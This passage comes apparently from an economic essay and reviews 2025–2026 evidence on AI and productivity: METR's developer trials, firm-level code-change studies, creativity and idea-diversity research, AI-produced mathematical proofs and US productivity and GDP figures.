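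All four authors work for Figma, which sells the tool, although an outside firm ran the sessions. Participants had a picture of the finished design to copy, so the trial left out finding out what the client wants, which takes designers a lot of their time in real projects.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found the same pattern in a larger group. They gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without AI. AI improved everyone's performance, but it helped less-educated people most. In a further exercise without AI, differences in underlying skills still affected the results, so AI had helped the less educated do the task without making them equally able to work alone. The call-centre results are more encouraging about learning, because when the AI assistant broke down, operators who had been using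 it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

Junior developers also gain more than senior ones. In a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, an AI assistant raised productivity by 26% on average. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

A worker who needs 20% less time gets 25% more done per hour (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), so the trials broadly support the figure of a quarter for tasks that suit AI. But a firm full of experts should expect less than the average, at least from the models in these trials, and some teams gain nothing. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that an AI agent did not help robotics developers finish more tasks, work faster or build things that worked better. The researchers were surprised, because AI had been able to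 do key steps of the same work in their earlier tests. They mainly blamed the differences between those tests and a real workplace, including the developers' inexperience with agents. Practice may help, since the AI users' code became more readable between the first and second days of the study, relative to the code of people working without AI.

### METR's trials with expert programmers

The best-known trial of experts comes from METR, the organisation that measures AI's time horizon. Between February and June 2025, it paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and expected most to take an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

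The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI, but they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in task time, so a minus sign means AI made people faster. The table also shows what each result would mean for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI. The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

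| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that other people have made the opposite mistake of announcing that METR had established an 18% boost. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

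The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Trials underestimate how much time AI saves when developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI shortens five of them to nine hours and the other five to two, it saves 45% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the first five, the measured saving will be only 10%. Trials also underestimate the saving when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

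METR made the problem worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task took.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That seems right, but developers' refusals to work without AI don't show how much higher the true figure is. In early 2025, developers were confident that AI was saving them time when it wasn't. They may also avoid working without it because that has become unpleasant, not just because it is slow. One returning developer hesitated to join because "I really like using AI!"

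### Why people misjudge the time they save

Company leaders and surveys often rely on workers' own estimates of how much time AI saves. To make such an estimate, a worker has to imagine doing the same job without AI, which can lead to large errors. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates were about 40 percentage points too high.

People also change which tasks they do when they get AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is 20 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on a chart, so the chart is probably worth much less than 20 hours of work. METR calls this task substitution. METR also distinguishes three gains that people tend to mix up: the gain on the tasks they did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work.

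People report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so.

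Records of what people did with AI avoid some of these errors. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code. Another AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit, because people use AI on the tasks it is good at and do the rest of their work without it.

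For example, someone might spend four hours a day coding with AI, at four times their old speed, and four hours in meetings. METR calculates that this person is 2.5 times as productive, since they do in eight hours what would have taken 20 without AI. But that only holds if there is four times as much useful code to write. If they only need the code that used to take four hours, they finish it in one, and their working day shrinks from eight hours to five, which makes them 1.6 times as productive.

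The trials can underestimate how much time AI saves. The person with the largest time saving kept more than two agents running at once on average, whereas METR's 2025 trial had developers complete one task at a time. A trial designed this way would miss much of the benefit of running several agents.

Anthropic's staff show how far apart the different measures can be. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic formula to estimate what this meant for their research:

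gain in research output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real gain in code is about 4.4 times and the gain in research output is about 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the method.

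In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the typical answer was that AI had quadrupled their output. A month later the company said AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. Both could be true, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. But a reader who saw only the survey would expect research to be moving much faster than it was.

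METR has since examined Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

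### Do better models save more time?

Most of the published trials tested models that are now obsolete. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) gathered 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised, all published between 2022 and 2025. Anyone forecasting for 2031 needs to know how the savings grow as AI improves.

The forecast that AI will raise US output by 20% in ten years comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which tried to measure how much time and effort AI saves. Its author, Ali Merali of Yale, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly online. Each received one of 13 AI models of different ages and sizes, or no AI, and did a job that took about 26 minutes on average, such as correcting a report on whether a textile company should invest in Greece. They earned $15, or $30 if an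 experienced colleague in the same field gave their work at least five points out of seven.

Merali found that people took about 8% less time for each year by which their model was newer. A model trained with ten times as much computing power saved about 6%, but that effect could easily be due to chance. The 8% is also somewhat doubtful, because the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, which mixes the benefit of better AI with the benefit of having any AI at all.

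Merali also starts the forecast from an 81% rise in earnings per minute, which seems too high. He divides a gain of $0.56 a minute by $0.69, which appears to be the baseline for a single profession and task. People without AI earned $0.98 a minute on average, which makes the gain 57%.

Average earnings per minute can also rise when AI saves no time overall. If two people each take 30 minutes to do a $15 task, each earns $0.50 a minute. If AI lets one finish in 10 minutes but slows the other to 50, their average rises to $0.90 a minute, even though their combined time is still an hour. In Merali's trial, the average time was 9% shorter with AI, a difference of less than two and a half minutes out of almost 27, which could also be due to chance.

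To reach 20%, Merali assumes that the 8% yearly saving continues, and uses its level after five years as the average for the decade:

1.813 ÷ 0.92^5 ≈ 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%

If the same trend starts from the 9% fall in average time instead, the time saving reaches 40% after five years, which makes people about 67% more productive. By Merali's method, output would then rise by about 7.6% over the decade. He also assumes that using AI is worth the cost for every task it can speed up, which raises the forecast. But he keeps the share of such tasks at 19.9%, an estimate from 2023, and AI can do a good deal more now.

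On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI scored an average of 3.5 out of seven for quality, and people with AI scored about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong. Yet the best models scored more than six when they did the work alone, so people must have made good drafts worse. These tasks came with all the necessary information, whereas in a real firm the employee often knows things that the AI doesn't. Still, if people also make AI's work worse in other jobs, firms will get little extra quality from better models until they let AI do whole tasks. We could then learn little from trials of people working with AI about the automation that Amodei and Suleyman predict.

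Merali's participants used simple chatbots, and their gains on tasks that required several steps with other software were small and could have been due to chance. Agents can now do many of those steps themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November, is the newest trial. It tested much stronger models and found a far larger improvement. To get around people's refusal to work without AI, the pilot gave it to everyone, randomly assigning each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model.

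With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus users did in eight, a saving of 45%. At Merali's rate of 8% a year, a saving that large would take seven years of progress, but the two models came out less than a year apart. The pilot covered only one task, and it doesn't let us estimate how much time either model saves compared with no AI. The task also suited AI unusually well, because an agent can time the program after every change and check immediately whether it has improved. A manager who asks AI for a better business plan may have to wait a year to find out whether the plan is better.

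## Whether AI makes work more creative

The quality of creative work is harder to measure than the time it takes. Most researchers ask judges to rate how novel and useful the work is, which are the two parts of the definition of creativity. These ratings depend a lot on who the judges are.

Other researchers use tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different answers to an open question. In one, people list unusual uses for a brick. In another, they name words that are as unrelated as possible, such as "apple", "justice" and "galaxy". These tests are quick to score, but few jobs consist of tasks like these.

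To measure variety, researchers compare all the works in a set. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compares the lists *a* and *b* of every pair:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. A low average means the set is varied, though nonsense texts would also score low. The most demanding measure is whether experts accept a result as new and correct, which works well for proofs but badly for poems.

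### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known experiment is Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could get one plot idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

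Stories by writers who could use one AI idea were rated 5.4% more novel and 3.7% more useful. With five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But the stories written with AI were also more alike, by about a tenth on the researchers' scale. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of people who build software by describing it to AI, attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the writers stayed close to the model's ideas.

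Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | Confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, against people alone | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 | 100 |
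| Creativity of people with AI, against people alone | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 |
| Variety of ideas from people with AI, against people alone | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 means the average person with AI does better than about 61% of people without it. That gain is small, and it came from laypeople, who had an effect of 0.65, while academics and business people had no measurable gain. The loss of variety is much larger than the gain in creativity, but only four studies measured it.

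The apparent tie between AI and people is the least reliable of the three results. More than half of the 100 comparisons come from a single paper, and another 12 come from a study of story writing that included weak early models such as Alpaca and Dolly. A standard correction for missing studies moves the estimate from −0.05 to 0.36, in AI's favour. The researchers report in their methods section that they found no substantial bias, which is hard to reconcile with that correction. They stopped collecting studies in May 2025, so their figures describe models that are now old.

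The evidence that AI reduces variety has since become stronger. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used several methods to remeasure the variety of ideas in four earlier studies, and found less variety with AI in all 32 comparisons. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found a similar effect in essays, with those by people adding two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as those by GPT-4.

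Switching to another company's model may not make ideas much more varied. For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to people and to 22 models. Answers from different models resembled one another more than answers from different people did.

AI can also make ideas more useful but less novel. In a crowdsourcing contest for business ideas, the solutions from people working alone were more novel, while those from people using AI scored higher on feasibility and value. Whether AI made the contestants more creative depends on how much weight a company gives to novelty and to usefulness.

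### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A weakness of all these ratings is that judges see the idea but not what comes of it. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford have shown how much this matters.

"Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?" (2024) compared ideas for studies of language models from 49 paid researchers with ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent read related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The team then had a model rewrite every human and AI idea in the same style, to make the source harder to guess. About 79 researchers scored the ideas out of ten without being told which came from AI. The AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones.

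For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si's team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares scores for the same ideas before and after they were carried out, using figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

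| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones (6.00 against 4.83). After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the AI ideas lost their lead, but the study doesn't show that they were worse.

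The main difference was that the reviewers could now see results, whereas with the proposals they had to guess whether the methods would work. Their guesses had been about right for the human ideas but far too generous for the AI ones. Si's team ruled out the explanation that the people doing the experiments had spoiled the ideas by altering them. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by a point. Testing an idea doesn't make it less novel, so some of that novelty was probably in the wording.

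The model in this study dates from mid-2024, and today's agents can run many such experiments themselves, drop the ideas that fail and try again. Si's team suggested building systems that learn from results like this. This approach should work best where an agent can test ideas quickly and cheaply.

### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, a computer can check the finished work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

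OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to find its proof. Staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. After that result, staff moved agents over from the other prize problems. They also passed the most useful insights between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

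People therefore chose the problem and steered the search, and had already supplied the main approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it, Scientific American reports, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were taking it further with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The proof is remarkable, but it isn't the best evidence that AI can have a new idea.

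A better example is OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The conjecture is that even when some choice of numbers would satisfy 99% of the equations, finding numbers that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that no fast method exists unless one also exists for thousands of other hard problems.

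Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Earlier attempts had got stuck using two known codes, which spread information over many symbols so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help.

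She then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. In a talk abstract that appears in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she still called the code new but described it in more familiar terms, as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is one of the two that had failed before. The AI had changed a known tool in a way that specialists had missed for years, and much original human work comes about the same way. The novelty scores in Si's study fell once reviewers saw the results, but Moshkovitz still considered the code new after much closer study.

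OpenAI released the proof on 6 October as one of 722 papers. The papers report solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open research problems that OpenAI had given the model, or about 9% (TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026)). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

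Some of the results contradicted experts, many of whom had expected that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers could be reduced to roughly n². In October OpenAI proved that it could be reduced to n^2.25, and on 24 November it proved that nothing faster is possible. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he never expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A model that only repeated its training text would be more likely to reproduce what the experts believed.

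But new mathematics isn't always useful. One October paper beat a speed limit from the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. The new method raises a factor of log n in the running time to the power of about 0.9999999999999. On a billion numbers, this saves less than one step in a trillion. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a few days before OpenAI's announcement that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would be intellectually interesting but wouldn't radically change how people model the weather (Tao, 2026).

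### What a computer can check

Lean checks whether a proof proves a given statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who forgets to exclude it will write a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. About 290 of the October results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. OpenAI also withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

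A correct proof can also be useless to a reader. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced with an internal Anthropic model, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three of November's AI proofs by how well people had digested them and puts this one last.

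The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that a certified answer is only half of a solution, because mathematicians also want ideas they can understand and reuse. Tao had worried that an AI answer might spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of such ideas. That risk is still real, but it looks smaller since the autumn. Moshkovitz gave a public lecture on the Unique Games proof within a month of its release. When an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, other experts produced a readable account within days of the announcement.

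### Which forecasts the proofs support

The proofs fulfill Altman's forecast of "novel insights". They also bear on Anthropic's survey of what people expect by 2030, in which 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but proving the Riemann hypothesis is surely an achievement of that rank. If mathematics counts, those staff were right and most of the public was wrong.

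The proofs are evidence so far that AI makes discoveries sooner than people would, but they do not settle Altman's forecast that it will make discoveries people cannot make alone. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture given a few more years. As rumours of the Unique Games proof spread, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own (Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026)).

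Hassabis's doubt about AGI, that AI may struggle to come up with hypotheses, also remains unresolved. People had posed nearly all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, often decades earlier. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also invent concepts and ask new questions. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) sees deciding which mathematics is worth doing as a role people can keep. The new code in the Unique Games proof shows that AI can invent a concept when it needs one to reach a goal, but not that it can choose a good goal.

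The forecasts about novels, designs and business strategies are almost untested. No program can check whether a novel is good, and a company can't repeat a year to compare two strategies. AI companies can train a model on millions of proofs that a computer has marked right or wrong, but for novels they have to rely on readers' opinions, which are slow to collect and easily swayed by flattery, so progress will probably be slower than in mathematics. In Holzner's meta-analysis, AI working alone was clearly worse than people at creative writing (g = −0.72), though most of the models were weak by today's standards. Publishers could test Amodei's forecast of "extremely good novels" by judging manuscripts without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them.

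### How much the loss of variety matters

A reader who wants one good story is better off if AI improves the average story. A publisher who picks the best of a hundred manuscripts may not be. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that AI raises the average by 0.27 standard deviations, as in the meta-analysis. Without AI, the best of ten ideas is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average. With AI it is:

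0.27 + 1.54 × (the share of the original spread that remains)

If AI narrows the spread of quality by more than about 18%, the best of ten ideas gets worse even though the average improves. With a hundred ideas, a narrowing of 11% is enough, because the best is typically 2.51 standard deviations above the average. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they measured how similar the ideas were, not how much their quality varied, and similar ideas can still differ widely in quality.

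The narrowing extends beyond chatbots. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 67.9 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI did better individually while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. It also describes a study of 52,000 chess players who improved by learning from AI analysis but converged on similar openings. That may be no loss in chess, since some openings are better than others, but it would be a greater loss in science, where nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed.

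Some methods can restore the variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plot ideas from ten AI characters with different backgrounds and tastes, and the stories were about as varied as those that people wrote alone. Generating many ideas also helps. Si's agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and although only about 200 were distinct, that is far more than one researcher would write. OpenAI's staff encouraged their groups of agents to try different approaches to Navier–Stokes before they shared the results.

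These remedies need somebody who cares about the whole set of ideas. A research manager does, but a writer who gets a decent plot from AI has little reason to ask for a stranger one, and can't see that a thousand other writers have much the same plot. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of people, tasks and models. Those studies are therefore a poor basis for predicting how varied books or products will be in 2031. Much will depend on whether AI companies make their models give different people different ideas by default.

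## What firms and national statistics show so far

AI can make the economy grow faster only if people use the time it saves to produce more goods or services that somebody wants. Software companies offer the best evidence on whether this happens, because they adopted AI early and keep records of almost everything their programmers do.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues normally check before merging it.

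*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either result. But those methods may understate the effect because they exclude any increase that all developers shared at the same time, even if AI caused it.

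The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output between the first and ninth months, while light users gained nothing, although this may be because productive people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% on code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% on older ones, though that gap could be chance. The difference matters for forecasts because many banks, airlines and governments run on software written long before 2022.

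Although a public target gives people a reason to cheat, they don't seem to have done so by splitting one change into two, since the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat. That is only partly reassuring, because somebody has to notice a bad change before developers can revert it, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Each human reviewer still had twice as many pull requests to handle, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment.

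Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, still little compared with a programmer's salary. The company did not limit AI use and wanted it to succeed, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for other firms. They also stress that they counted code changes but did not measure their value.

### Where the gain shrinks

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain from lines of code through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer,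 and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions for people to use) | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits thus led to a 30% rise in releases. Releases may understate the gain if each one now contains more features, but the researchers found a similar pattern in app use. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces they examined. More of the new apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their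 own use, where much of the benefit could be.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the shrinkage. Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours to deliver, 30 of them coding and 70 everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding three times as fast:

70 + 30 ÷ 3 = 80 hours, and 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25

Suppose a software team takes 100 hours to deliver a piece of work, 30 of them spent coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the work takes 80 hours and the team delivers 25% faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain and the team would be only 43% faster. The gain shrinks if AI creates work for others. If 20 of the 70 hours are review, and larger changes make review take 50% longer, the 80 hours become 90 and the team is only 11% faster.

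Demirer and colleagues estimate how badly the stages of software production depend on one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and below 1 when each is of little use without the other. The estimate is 0.25. In the standard formula, that gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code and human work start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity:

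output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Better coding models therefore won't add much to output by themselves. For larger gains, AI would also have to take over some of the stages after coding, which the newest agents have begun to do.

### Other workplaces

AI can have a larger effect when it helps with the whole job. The 14% gain among call-centre operators comes from a study of about 5,000 operators by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Some operators got the assistant months before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The least experienced operators gained most, about a third. Answering customers was nearly all these operators did, so few other tasks limited the gain.

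In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and programmers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. The records showed almost no effect on pay or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

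This doesn't prove that output stayed the same, because employers can keep the whole gain or workers can use the saved time to rest. But a saving of 3% would be hard to detect in any firm's accounts. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents existed, so they are a better guide to chatbots than to AI in 2026.

Surveys of managers also find wide adoption and small returns. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

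Company leaders sound more enthusiastic when they talk to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that they increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, but that the effects aren't clear in national data. Executives have good reason to credit AI on a call that may affect their share price, so anonymous surveys deserve more weight.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

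AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies spend on data centres, which adds to demand straight away, and people produce more by using AI. Only the second can support the growth that AI companies predict.

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them. But in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the building boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

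Imports explain most of the difference. If an American company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $10,000 to investment and subtract $10,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Spending above the trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, and about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

The boom in share prices has raised GDP about as much as the construction has, because richer shareholders spend more. Each has raised the level of GDP by about 0.3%, for a total of about 0.6%. A 0.3% rise spread over a little more than two years adds only about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth.

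A much more dramatic figure from Furman still circulates. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that the US economy would have barely grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. Many readers concluded that AI was holding up the whole economy, but the calculation exaggerates the importance of this spending because it removes the spending without also removing the imports. Without the boom, interest rates would probably also have been lower, and other companies would have built more.

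If both booms ended, Furman's model suggests growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. People might then declare AI a failure just as firms were learning to use it. Likewise, we can't judge from a year of heavy construction whether Amodei's growth forecast is on track.

Furman's 0.3% and 0.6% figures leave out any gain from using AI. He believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he estimated in July that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. He expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, and rejects the 10% growth that some in Silicon Valley predict.

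### The productivity figures

On 8 December the US government published strong productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives several growth rates for output per hour, which differ enough that they could support either an optimistic or a sceptical view.

| Output per hour in the United States | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Nonfarm business, third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |
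| Nonfarm business, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Nonfarm business, since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| Nonfarm business, 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Nonfarm business, since 1947 | 2.2% |
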